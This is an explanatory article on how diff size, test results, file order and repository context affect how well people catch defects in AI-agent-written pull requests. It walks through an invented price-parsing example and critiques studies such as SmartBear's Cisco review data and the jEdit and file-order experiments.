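# How diff size, test results and repository context affect human review of AI-written code

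## What code reviewers see and how their accuracy is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a code change before it joins the main version of a project. The practice grew out of the formal inspections that Michael Fagan described in 1976. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) contrasts those expert panels and meetings with today's lighter practice, which often involves just an author, one reviewer and a web tool. For most of that history people wrote the changes, but many of the changes that people have to approve now come from coding agents, AI systems that read a project's files, edit them, run commands and submit a finished change. Whether reviewers catch the flaws in those changes depends partly on what they are shown, and measuring how many they catch requires knowing which flaws were there.

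### One pull request, from request to merge

Take an invented example. An online shop has a program that imports suppliers' price lists, and someone reports that the import stops at any price with a thousands separator, such as "1,299.00". A maintainer (one of the people who look after the project) passes the report to a coding agent. The agent finds the function that turns text into a price, edits it, writes a test, runs the project's other tests and opens a pull request: a proposed change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the project. Since an agent wrote the code, this is an agent pull request. The reviewer mainly sees the diff, which displays the change as lines added (+) and removed (-), with a few unchanged lines around them:

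```diff
 shop/prices.py
 def parse_price(text):
     """Return the price in cents."""
-    return round(float(text) * 100)
+    cleaned = text.replace(",", "")
+    return round(float(cleaned) * 100)

 tests/test_prices.py
+def test_thousands_separator():
+    assert parse_price("1,299.00") == 129900
```

The new code deletes every comma and converts what remains into cents. Above the diff, the agent has written that the change strips thousands separators before parsing and that all tests pass. A green tick shows that the change passed continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the project and runs its automatic checks on each proposed change. The tick covers only the checks that the project has. Reviewers also give the tick different weight depending on who wrote the code. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-written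 revisions that had passed CI than human-written ones that had passed, for all eight types of change. The question about AI code always came second and also mentioned extra explanation from a human, so the gap is an upper bound on the effect of authorship.

The trouble in the shop's case lies in a file outside the diff. The shop also imports price lists from Germany, where people write 12.50 euros as "12,50", and the German importer contains these lines:

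```python
try:
    cents = parse_price(field)
except ValueError:
    cents = parse_price(field.replace(",", "."))
```

Before the change, `parse_price` failed on "12,50", the importer caught the error, and a second attempt with a full stop in place of the comma gave the right price. Now the first attempt drops the comma and returns 1,250 euros without an error, and no test covers the case. This is a defect, a flaw that makes code behave wrongly. To find it, the reviewer needs repository context, which is the project's code, conventions and history outside the diff. The reviewer sees the agent's trajectory, the record of its messages, commands, edits and test runs, only if someone supplies it, but it might also help because it would show whether the agent ever opened the importer.

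*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) outlines a process in which reviewers can accept a change, reject it or ask for rework. The shop's reviewer asks for rework because the variable name `cleaned` is vague. This is a maintainability issue, which means it concerns style or upkeep and doesn't affect the program's behaviour. The agent picks a better name, CI runs again, the reviewer approves, and the maintainer merges the pull request. The reviewer has read every line of the diff and improved the code a little, but has missed a hundredfold pricing error.

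### What review is for, and whether it finds bugs

Reviewers often comment on names and structure. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports, from experience and data at Microsoft, that at least half of all review comments there concerned long-term maintainability and only about 15% pointed to a possible defect. Beller and colleagues studied edits instead of comments. They classified more than 1,400 changes that two open-source projects had made to code under review and found about three maintainability changes for each functional one. Both studies examined code written by people.

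Code review also has benefits that don't show up as edits. Bacchelli and Bird interviewed, observed and surveyed Microsoft developers for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but their reviews were less about defects than they expected and more about spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and finding alternative solutions. Spreading knowledge probably matters more when an agent wrote the code, because the reviewer may be the first person to read it.

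Czerwonka and colleagues took the finding that 15% of review comments are about defects as support for their title. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post written in reply, objects that this share depends on what else reviewers write. The objection is right. Suppose a change has four defects and two reviewers each find the same three. One writes only those three comments, and the other adds seventeen about naming. Defects account for 100% of the first reviewer's comments and 15% of the second's, although both found three quarters of the defects.

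The reply assumes an average of four comments per review and concludes that more than half of reviews would then flag a defect, which does not necessarily follow. If 15% of comments concern defects, four comments per review give an average of 0.6 defect comments. The share of reviews with at least one would be 60% if no review had more than one, but about 48% if defect comments were spread randomly across all comments. The post also cites a rate of roughly one defect found per ten minutes of reviewing, which does not show how many defects the reviewer missed. The Microsoft figures also leave out missed defects, so they cannot settle whether review finds bugs.

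### Four measures and a worked example

The detection rate is the share of the defects in a change that a reviewer finds. Older research often reports defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed. Two other measures concern the verdict on the whole pull request. A reviewer makes a wrong approval by accepting a change that contains a defect serious enough to block it, and a wrong rejection by refusing a change that is correct and acceptable.

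Suppose one reviewer judges 20 pull requests totaling 2,000 changed lines. Eight contain one known serious defect each, and twelve are sound. The reviewer rejects five of the eight defective pull requests and approves the other three. The reviewer names the actual defect in four of those rejections and objects to something else in the fifth. The reviewer also approves ten of the sound pull requests and rejects two.

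| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | defects found ÷ defects present | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |
| Defect density | defects found ÷ thousands of lines reviewed | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 per thousand lines |
| Wrong approval rate | defective pull requests approved ÷ all defective pull requests | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% |
| Wrong rejection rate | sound pull requests rejected ÷ all sound pull requests | 2 ÷ 12 = 16.7% |

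The detection rate and the wrong approval rate do not add up to 100%, because the reviewer rejected one bad change for the wrong reason. Defect density depends on the code as well as the reviewer. If the same eight defects had been spread over 4,000 lines, density would have halved even though the reviewer found just as many. The wrong approval and wrong rejection rates have to appear together, because a reviewer who approves everything has a wrong rejection rate of zero.

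The chance that an approved change is defective is separate from these figures and depends on what share of the submitted changes are defective. Here 3 of 13 approvals were wrong, or 23%. If only one pull request in ten were defective, a reviewer with the same error rates would be wrong in about 5% of approvals.

Many experiments report an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of an outcome change when a condition changes. The reviewer above found four defects and missed four, so the odds of finding one were 4 to 4, or 1. If the same reviewer found only two of eight in much larger diffs, the odds would be 2 to 6, or 0.33. The odds ratio would then also be 0.33, even though the detection rate had only halved. Eight defects are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, since a standard 95% interval around four out of eight runs from about 22% to 78%.

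### Where the true answer comes from

Calculating any of these rates except density requires a list of what was actually wrong with the code, which researchers call ground truth. They get this list in three main ways.

The most controlled way to measure reviewers' accuracy is to plant defects in a change, so that experimenters know what a reviewer should find and can give every participant the same code. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 people reviewed a five-file Java change containing two planted defects, both of kinds familiar from human programmers' work. Relying on familiar defects is a weakness when studying review of AI-written code, because an agent that has run the project's tests until they pass has already removed many of the obvious mistakes, and the defects that remain may not resemble textbook mistakes. The list of planted defects can also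 be incomplete if the original code had flaws.

Other researchers find defects in a project's history by tracing a later fix back to the pull request that caused the problem. These defects are real and mattered enough for someone to fix. The usual tracing method, SZZ, looks up which earlier change added the lines that a fix removed. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, points out that this cannot work when the fix removes no lines or the change that caused the defect added none. SZZ can also identify the wrong change. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had an AI model recheck 1,168 traced pairs for their benchmark CRBugBench and kept 736. In the shop's case, someone eventually notices a teapot priced at 1,250 euros and rewrites the German importer. SZZ would then trace the defect to the person who wrote the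 importer years ago, and the agent's pull request would still be counted as sound.

Simpler ways of linking fixes to their causes miss some fixes too. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 agent pull requests that open-source projects had merged, nearly all in the first half of 2025, and verified a follow-up fix for 4.5% of them. They counted only fixes that arrived within 30 days and touched a file from the original change, so they too would have missed the repair to the importer. They treat their rates as lower bounds.

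The main limitation of mined defects is that they include only bugs somebody later noticed. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that existed in 20 repositories at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the rate of fixes, they estimate that maintainers would fix 7,200 to 9,400 such bugs within ten years, so the list holds perhaps a quarter to a third of even the bugs that would get fixed in that time. When they had AI agents search the same code, a panel of AI judges confirmed as real bugs 84% of the agents' findings that were not on the list, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel.

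An incomplete list of known defects distorts the scores of good reviewers in particular. If one of the two "wrong" rejections in the worked example were based on a real defect that nobody had recorded, the wrong rejection rate would fall from 17% to 9% and the detection rate would rise to five out of nine. Mined collections also reflect the biases of their sources. Just over half of the 174 verified tasks described in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) come from two Python projects, Django and SymPy.

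Withheld tests are the third source, and the one best suited to studying agents' own mistakes. The researcher lets an agent finish a change, then runs tests the agent never saw and labels the change wrong if it fails them. This works on thousands of real agent changes, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and 19.78% of the agent patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real pull requests are sometimes so strict that they reject correct changes, because their authors wrote them to check one particular solution.

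In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran into both problems. They had AI models review 90 agent-written patches and used the strengthened tests to label each patch correct or wrong. When they rechecked the labels, they changed 11 of them. Eight patches labelled wrong were acceptable, and most of these had failed because a test required a detail that wasn't in the issue, such as a particular helper name. Three patches labelled correct failed on inputs that the tests didn't cover. For 32 of the 55 patches still labelled wrong after these corrections, the failing test may check something the issue didn't require.

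A failing test marks the whole change as faulty. This is enough to count wrong approvals and wrong rejections, which Shen and colleagues call false successes and false alarms. To measure a detection rate, someone must also read each review and judge whether the reviewer identified the fault.

### Merges, comments and review time

Most pull requests have no list of known defects to check the review against, so researchers who study them in bulk often rely on GitHub's records of whether someone merged the change, how many comments it drew and how long it stayed open. The shop's pull request was merged with the defect still in it, even after a comment and a round of rework.

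Merge decisions depend on more than correctness. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Maintainers' judgments also vary. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three projects reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know the patches' source, and they accepted 68%. They worked without CI, and standards may have changed since the original merges, but disagreement on about a third of the patches is still large given that some studies treat merge decisions as the correct answer.

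Counting comments can understate or overstate how much review took place. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. A person who reads closely and finds nothing to say can leave the same record as one who never looked. Where people did comment, 28% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error. In the human-written projects that Beller and colleagues studied, 7–35% of review comments led to no change, and 10–22% of the changes were not prompted by a comment.

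Review time includes both reading and waiting. Czerwonka and colleagues report a median of about 24 hours from request to final sign-off at Microsoft, far longer than anyone spends reading one diff. Among the agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, those that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and drawn slightly fewer review comments and verdicts. But within a single repository, with the number of files held constant, review time made no clear difference, and ten times as much review activity was associated with 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, perhaps because difficult changes attract both. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) found similarly unstable results in human-written code from Qt and Google Chrome. Its models of which components would have defects after release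 fitted as well or better without discussion length, rushed reviews or any other measure of review.

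## How detection changes with the size of the change

Advice to keep code changes small often sets a limit of 200 to 400 lines per review. That limit comes from a 2006 study at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. The study looked at human reviews of human-written code. It measured defect density, the number of defects found per line of code, which can fall as changes grow even if reviewers work just as well. Other research gives better evidence that reviewers miss more defects when they spend less time on each line, but little evidence supports any particular size limit.

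### The 2006 Cisco study

The study followed the team behind MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing product. For ten months, 50 developers in Bangalore, Budapest and San José reviewed every change before it entered version control. They used SmartBear's own tool, Code Collaborator, which showed the old and new code side by side and logged the number of lines, the time spent and the defects reported. The rules did not allow in-person review meetings.

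SmartBear summarized the results in an article for CM Crossroads. The developers completed 2,500 reviews covering a total of 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. That is more than three times the maximum SmartBear later recommended. A few huge reviews may have raised the average, or the total may include unchanged lines in the files under review.

When SmartBear plotted defect density against the number of lines under review, density dropped sharply above 200 lines. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also plotted density against reading speed and concluded that nobody should review faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It suggested that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

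SmartBear also advised reviewers to stop after about an hour, partly because 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a SmartBear white paper, instead derives a limit of 300 to 600 lines from a limit of 60 to 90 minutes. The size and time limits are therefore not independent findings, although SmartBear says that other research on concentration supports the time limit.

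SmartBear didn't fully trust the defects recorded in its tool's database, so it counted them by reading the discussions in 300 of the 2,500 reviews, chosen at random. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post that quotes the full report at length, Conley explains that a defect meant any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, including renamed variables as well as bugs. In the online shop example, the reviewer asked for a better name than `cleaned` and missed a hundredfold pricing error, and that review would have counted as finding one defect. If reviewers of large changes stop commenting on names, defect density falls even when they catch just as many bugs.

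The sampled reviews found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the reviews, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between 10 and 130 defects per thousand lines. When a reviewer found nothing, it's impossible to tell from the discussion whether the code was clean or the reviewer missed every defect.

### How density can fall without any loss of skill

Jason Cohen, the lead author of SmartBear's book about the study, told Dr. Dobb's that defect density was the most useful metric the company had found. SmartBear treated it as a measure of how effective a review was. In CM Crossroads, it argued correctly that when two reviewers read the same code, the one who finds more defects has done the better job. SmartBear then divided the number of defects found by the number of lines to compare reviews of different code, which is fair only if small and large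 changes contain equally many defects per line. Its white paper defines density as the defects found in a given amount of code, "not how many there are".

Density is a flawed measure even when defects are equally common in every change. Suppose every change contains 50 defects per thousand lines. The reviewer has one hour per change and can find at most 15 defects in that time, because each takes about four minutes to spot, understand and write up.

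| Lines in the change | Defects present | Defects found in one hour | Defects found per thousand lines | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100% |
| 400 | 20 | 15 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 30% |

Density falls by 70% between the smallest and the largest change, although the reviewer is just as skilled and works just as hard. The detection rate falls too, so the reviewer does miss more defects, but this is because of the one-hour limit. At the same pace, the reviewer would find all 50 defects in the 1,000-line change in three hours and 20 minutes, and density would return to 50.

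Density can also fall without a drop in the detection rate. If the 1,000-line change mostly renames a function across the project, it might contain only 15 defects. A reviewer who found them all would again have a density of 15, and on SmartBear's plot this review would look the same as the one that missed 35 of 50 defects.

Very small changes can produce very high densities. The shop's diff has five added or removed lines, so the request for a better variable name alone gives a density of 200 per thousand lines, well above the top of the Cisco range. Catching the pricing error too would have made it 400. According to the report that Conley quotes, reviews of fewer than 200 lines often had several times the average density. Small line counts alone account for some of this, since one find in a 20-line change gives the same density as 50 finds in a 1,000-line change.

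### Separating size from time per line

SmartBear's speed limit has a similar weakness, because reading speed is part of the formula for density:

defects per thousand lines = defects found per hour ÷ thousands of lines read per hour

SmartBear reported that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the review. If that rate were constant, defect density would be 50 per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. It would fall below the study's average of 32 at about 470 lines an hour. This is close to SmartBear's reported threshold of 450 lines an hour, above which density was below average in 87% of cases. The speed limit may therefore be only the speed at which a constant rate of finding defects produces average density.

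The evidence for a steady rate is thin, though. SmartBear based the claim on the fact that reviewers found fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94% of reviews, but that figure includes the 61% of reviews in which they found none. Conley also doubted the claim, arguing that the rate should depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience.

The steady rate is also hard to reconcile with SmartBear's other results. The full report found no clear relationship between the size of a change and how fast people read it. If neither reading speed nor finds per hour depends on size, the formula implies that density shouldn't either. Yet the study's best-known result is that density falls sharply as size increases. SmartBear did notice that a few small reviews had especially high rates of finds, and those may account for much of the fall.

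Reading faster can still lower the share of defects a reviewer finds, even if the number found per hour stays the same. Suppose 600 lines contain 30 defects and two reviewers each find 15 an hour. The one who spends two hours on the code finds all 30, while the one who spends one hour finds half. To learn whether size also matters, researchers would need to compare large and small changes read at the same pace, but the Cisco study did not control the pace.

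### The claim that reviews find 70 to 90% of defects

SmartBear's white paper also claims that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70 to 90% of the defects. SmartBear's web page *Best Practices for Code Review* repeats the figure directly after describing the Cisco study, which makes it look like one of the study's results. Neither text gives a source for the figure, and it doesn't appear in SmartBear's summary in CM Crossroads or in the conclusions that Conley copied from the full report.

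This number could not have come from the Cisco data, because SmartBear counted defects in review discussions, which include only those that reviewers found.

Rules of thumb about how many defects code contains do not give a reliable detection rate. In CM Crossroads, SmartBear suggested expecting at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. If these were the true totals, the Cisco average of 32 defects found per thousand lines would mean a detection rate of at most 64% for new code and more than 100% for mature code.

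### Review speed in 617 programs

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, come much closer to measuring a detection rate. They analysed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own work and log every defect they find while reviewing, compiling and testing it. Any defect found after the review counts as one it missed.

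Kemerer and Paulk found that review speed made a significant difference even after they controlled statistically for the programmers' ability and other parts of the process. Programmers who reviewed at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code reviews and nearly two thirds in their design reviews.

The share of defects found, more than half, is probably well below SmartBear's 70 to 90%, even though SmartBear's advice allows reviews up to twice as fast (400 lines in 60 minutes). The true share may have been even lower, because the logs omit defects that testing never exposed.

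The figure doesn't apply to agent pull requests. These programmers were reviewing their own code and knew what they had meant to write, whereas the reviewer of an agent's change has to work that out. They also reviewed their code before compiling it, so the defects they found include errors a compiler would have caught, which a coding agent has normally fixed before it opens a pull request. The link between review speed and missed defects seems more likely to apply, since an unfamiliar change presumably takes longer to understand than one's own.

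Paulk (2005) notes that even teams that review consistently may go faster than the recommended speed. The dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, used the same kind of data along with data from software projects.

### Code, reviewers and team size at Lucent

Nine years before the Cisco study, researchers had already faced the problem of not knowing how many defects the code contained. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covered 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where professional developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11. When there were two teams, some developers had to repair the defects the first team found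 before the second team started. Team size, the number of teams and repairs between inspections made no significant difference to how many defects the reviewers found.

Porter and colleagues wanted to measure the share of defects that reviewers found, but nobody knew how many the code contained. They considered estimating the total from the overlap between reviewers. If two reviewers each find ten defects and five are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20. This didn't work at Lucent because reviewers often had no defects in common, which makes the formula divide by zero. Tracking the code through testing and customer use would have been the most accurate method, but the results would have come long after the project ended. They used defect density instead, although they called it inaccurate.

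*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), a second paper on the same 88 inspections, modelled the number of defects found. Larger pieces of code yielded more defects, with a correlation of 0.40, so size alone accounted for about 16% of the variation. A model that combined the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether each of two particular reviewers took part explained about half of the variation.

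In that model, measured in sums of squares, code size contributed 60, the part of the compiler 44, and the two reviewers together 67. Team size, the number of sessions and repairs between sessions contributed a combined 8. In this project, who was on the team affected the number of finds about as much as the size of the code did.

These figures can't show whether reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in larger pieces, because larger pieces also have more defects to find. The model used the logarithm of size, which fitted better than size itself, but this doesn't imply diminishing returns here. The model was a Poisson regression, which normally models the logarithm of the count, so the number of defects found can rise more slowly than size, in proportion to it, or faster.

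Porter and colleagues also recorded how long each reviewer spent preparing. Preparation time correlated only weakly (0.26) with the number of defects found. The researchers left it out of their model because careful reading turns up more defects, but each defect also takes time to examine and write down. Kemerer and Paulk's result is open to the same doubt. They allowed for differences in ability in their models but did not assign the review speeds, so some reviews may have been slow because there were many defects to find.

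### File counts and later bugs in 330,343 pull requests

In the largest recent study of size, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) measured size in files instead of lines. They collected 330,343 merged pull requests that each changed at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. They looked at how review comments and later bug fixes related to the number of files and to a file's position in the list that reviewers see. They did not separate agent pull requests from others, but people probably wrote most of the code, since the projects are mature and many have long histories.

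Each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that a given file would draw a comment by about 8.7%. If a file in a two-file pull request had an even chance of drawing a comment, the chance would fall to about one in three with ten files and one in six with 20. The reviewer would still comment on about three files in both of the larger pull requests, compared with one in the smallest. Some of the drop in each file's chance of a comment may be harmless, because large pull requests often include files with nothing to discuss, such as ones where only an import has changed.

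Later bug fixes were less common for files in mid-sized pull requests than for files in very small or very large ones. The next change was a bug fix for 35.1% of files in pull requests with ten files, compared with more than 60% in those with two or three files and over 59% in those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them.

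That explanation is possible, but the comparison doesn't hold the project or the type of change constant. Many small pull requests may be bug fixes in troublesome files, which would soon need more fixes however well people reviewed the changes. The sudden dip at ten files could come from a few projects that often make routine changes of that size. Rahman and colleagues advise against treating ten files as an ideal.

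A file's position in the list made less difference. The share of files later involved in a bug rose from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth, an odds ratio of 1.22. Across all files, those with a later bug fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so some of the rise may reflect the size of the pull request. Some may also reflect what the files contain, because the tools list files alphabetically and file names are related to content. In the shop's project, for example, everything in `tests/` comes after everything in `shop/`.

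All these bug figures depend on how the researchers identified missed bugs. For each file, they looked at the next pull request that changed it. If a commit in that pull request modified the file and had a word such as "fix", "error" or "crash" in its message, they assumed the previous review had missed a bug. Two experienced developers checked 384 commits and agreed with the keyword labels 97% and 99% of the time. Their check confirms that the keywords identify bug fixes, but not that the bugs came from the previous pull request.

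Suppose the next person to edit `prices.py` after the shop's pull request fixes a rounding error that has been there for years. The method would count that error as a bug that reviewers missed in the thousands-separator change. Like SZZ, it would also fail to connect the later repair of the German importer to the agent's pull request.

By this measure, 57.49% of the 756,814 files had a missed bug. That figure may overstate how often reviewers miss bugs, because the total includes only files that someone changed again in a later pull request. Such files tend to change frequently, and the next change is often a fix of some kind. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a fix may concern an older defect or a new requirement, and they describe their labels as a proxy.

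A proxy this noisy can hide real effects as well as create false ones. If most of the fixes were unrelated to the previous review, even a large increase in missed bugs would barely change the overall rate. The weak associations in this study therefore do not show that size is unimportant, because later bug fixes, counted this way, provide little evidence about its effect.

### How firm the 400-line limit is

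SmartBear's publications differ on where defect density drops. Its article in CM Crossroads puts the drop at 200 lines, while the text of its white paper says density falls considerably beyond 300. Its *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says density is "almost zero after 400". That conflicts with the steady rate of 15 defects found per hour, at which a reviewer who read 1,000 lines in an hour would still find 15 defects per thousand lines.

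It is also unclear what the 400 lines include. Porter and colleagues excluded comments from their line counts, while a GitHub diff counts every added or removed line, including comments and blank lines, so the same change can be under the limit by one count and over it by the other.

In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) looked for natural limits in data from 2,529 NASA inspections of requirements, designs, code and other documents, and found none. NASA recommended a range for the number of pages to cover per hour. Before 1995, inspections within that range found an average of 15.6 defects, compared with 7.4 for the rest. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, and the difference was not significant.

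NASA also recommended keeping meetings under two hours, but teams found more defects in longer meetings, an average of 23.6 compared with 7.1 in shorter ones. Only 36 meetings ran that long, and they may have had more material to cover. Shull and Seaman plotted speed, meeting length and team size against the results and saw no obvious thresholds.

Other evidence suggests that large changes are harder to review. Researchers at Microsoft found that review comments become less useful once a change spans about 20 files. In CRBugBench, the 2026 benchmark of mined defects, AI reviewers were less likely to find the defect in larger changes (odds ratio 0.591). Neither result supports a limit of exactly 400 lines, so that limit is best treated as a convention that keeps changes short enough to read in one sitting. A 450-line change is not meaningfully riskier than a 390-line one. No study described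 here tested the limit on people reviewing code written by agents.

The evidence for allowing enough time per line is stronger, although the studies are old and the reviewers in the best of them were reading their own code. At 200 lines an hour, a 400-line change takes two hours to review and a 1,000-line change takes five. Someone who approves 400 lines after ten minutes has kept to the size limit but read at 2,400 lines an hour. This matters more with coding agents, which can write a large change much faster than a person can review it at 200 lines an hour.

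## Why big changes are hard, and what splitting and reordering do

Reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in large changes than in small ones, and a controlled experiment has shown this for one kind of defect. The usual explanations are that reviewers run out of working memory, that they pay less attention towards the end of the file list, that some defects are visible only when they compare distant pieces of code, and that one change often mixes several purposes. If these explanations are right, splitting changes and reordering files should help, but there is little evidence that either does. None of the experiments used pull requests from coding agents.

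### The same defect in a small and a large change

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, to review three changes to the text editor jEdit. The changes were written by people, and the researchers added extra defects to them. No participant had contributed to jEdit, and the reviews had no time limit.

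| Change | Files | Lines shown | Defects | Average time | Lines per hour | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 31 | 3 | 8.5 min | about 220 | 59% |
| Large A, mostly moved code | 7 | 490 | 9 | 23.9 min | about 1,230 | 35% |
| Large B, a new search feature | 7 | 233 | 10 | 26.9 min | about 520 | 35% |

The three changes contained different defects, so their overall rates can't be fairly compared. Baum and colleagues therefore also compared a single kind of defect, a method call with two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found it. Change A contained two such calls, and 32% to 40% of participants found each one. Among the 25 people who reviewed change A straight after the small change, ten found the swapped arguments in the small change but missed the first of the two in change A, and nobody did the reverse.

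The small change always came first, so tiredness could have contributed. Participants did lose patience, spending 30 minutes on average on their first large review and 21 on their second. But the gap for swapped arguments was about as wide for people who reviewed change A second as for those who reviewed it third, which suggests tiredness wasn't the main cause.

A more serious problem is that participants read the larger changes faster. They spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, seven on change B and three on change A. The experiment therefore doesn't separate size from reading speed any better than the Cisco study did, and Baum and colleagues say that faster reading or lower motivation could explain the result. Speed may not fully explain it, because participants read change A more than twice as fast as change B and still found the same share of its defects. However, moved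 code probably needs less reading.

Reviewers also found fewer defects per hour in the large changes (9.5) than in the small one (15.7). This counts against SmartBear's claim that reviewers find defects at a steady rate whatever the size of the review, although the small change also had more defects per line.

The detection rates may be too high. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, only 50 finished all three, and those who dropped out had done worse on the small review than those who finished.

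### Working memory and distant code

Working memory is the short-term store that people use while they process information. For example, a reviewer checking a method call has to remember the order of its arguments while scrolling to the method's definition. To measure working memory capacity, Baum and colleagues had 45 of the participants memorise sequences of letters and solve an arithmetic problem after each letter.

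If limited memory makes review hard, reviewers with higher memory scores should find more defects. They did so only for what the researchers call delocalized defects, which a reviewer finds by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The correlation for these was 0.24 on Kendall's scale, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Without ties, this would mean that in a random pair of reviewers, the one with the better memory found more of these defects 62% of the time. For all other defects, the correlation was practically zero (−0.01).

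Review time was a better predictor than memory. It was the only factor kept in a statistical model of all the defects a participant found, with about one more defect for every 15 extra minutes. Participants chose how long to spend, so the result doesn't establish that extra time caused them to find more defects. Kemerer and Paulk's result on review speed has the same weakness.

Another result makes memory look like a weaker explanation for the effect of size. If large changes overload memory, the performance of people with low memory scores should drop the most between a small change and a large one. Baum and colleagues tested this and found no effect close to statistical significance. A sample of 45 could easily miss a modest difference. The memory explanation is plausible, but for now it has little direct support.

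In the published averages, participants found delocalized defects less often than local ones in only one of the three changes. In the small change, they found the one delocalized defect 76% of the time and the two local ones 50% of the time. In change A, they found both kinds about 35% of the time. In change B, they found 21% of the delocalized defects and 41% of the local ones. Reviewers seem able to combine two pieces of code when both sit within 31 lines, and this may get harder as the distance grows. The pattern is only suggestive because the changes contained different defects in different code.

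The pricing error in the online shop is a worse kind of delocalized defect because half of it lies outside the diff. Participants in the jEdit experiment couldn't open the rest of the project, but they didn't need to, because every planted defect was visible in the code they had.

### Attention that fades down the file list

Many reviewers work down the alphabetical list of files that the tool shows them. In a talk, Bacchelli (2022) reported that in more than half of reviews, reviewers began with the first file shown, and that almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in order. People tend to pay less attention to items that come later in a sequence, which psychologists call attention decrement.

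Fregnan and colleagues tested whether this makes reviewers miss defects. They gave 106 participants a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each, and planted two unrelated defects, one in the first file and one in the last. For a random half of the participants, they swapped the positions of those two files.

One defect was a missed corner case. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got none. The other was a missing `break` statement in a list of shipping rates, which caused the program to continue into the next case and double the price of shipping to the UK.

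| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | Odds ratio, last against first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.36 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.69 |

Fregnan and colleagues report that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner-case defect when its file came last. The odds fell from 1.55 to 0.56, which means the probability fell by 25 percentage points, or about two fifths. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) says that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file. This overstates the drop and applies it to both defects in Fregnan's study instead of only the corner-case defect.

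The difference was not significant for the missing `break` (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this defect takes less effort to find because an experienced Java programmer recognises it on sight, whereas finding the corner case requires reading the documentation and comparing it with the code. One participant who missed the corner case admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough.

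This explanation makes sense, but the experiment doesn't establish that position affects the two defects differently. Reviewers found both less often in the last file, and with about 50 people in each group, the difference between the odds ratios (0.36 and 0.69) could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that position matters for some defects, but the experiment can't estimate precisely how much.

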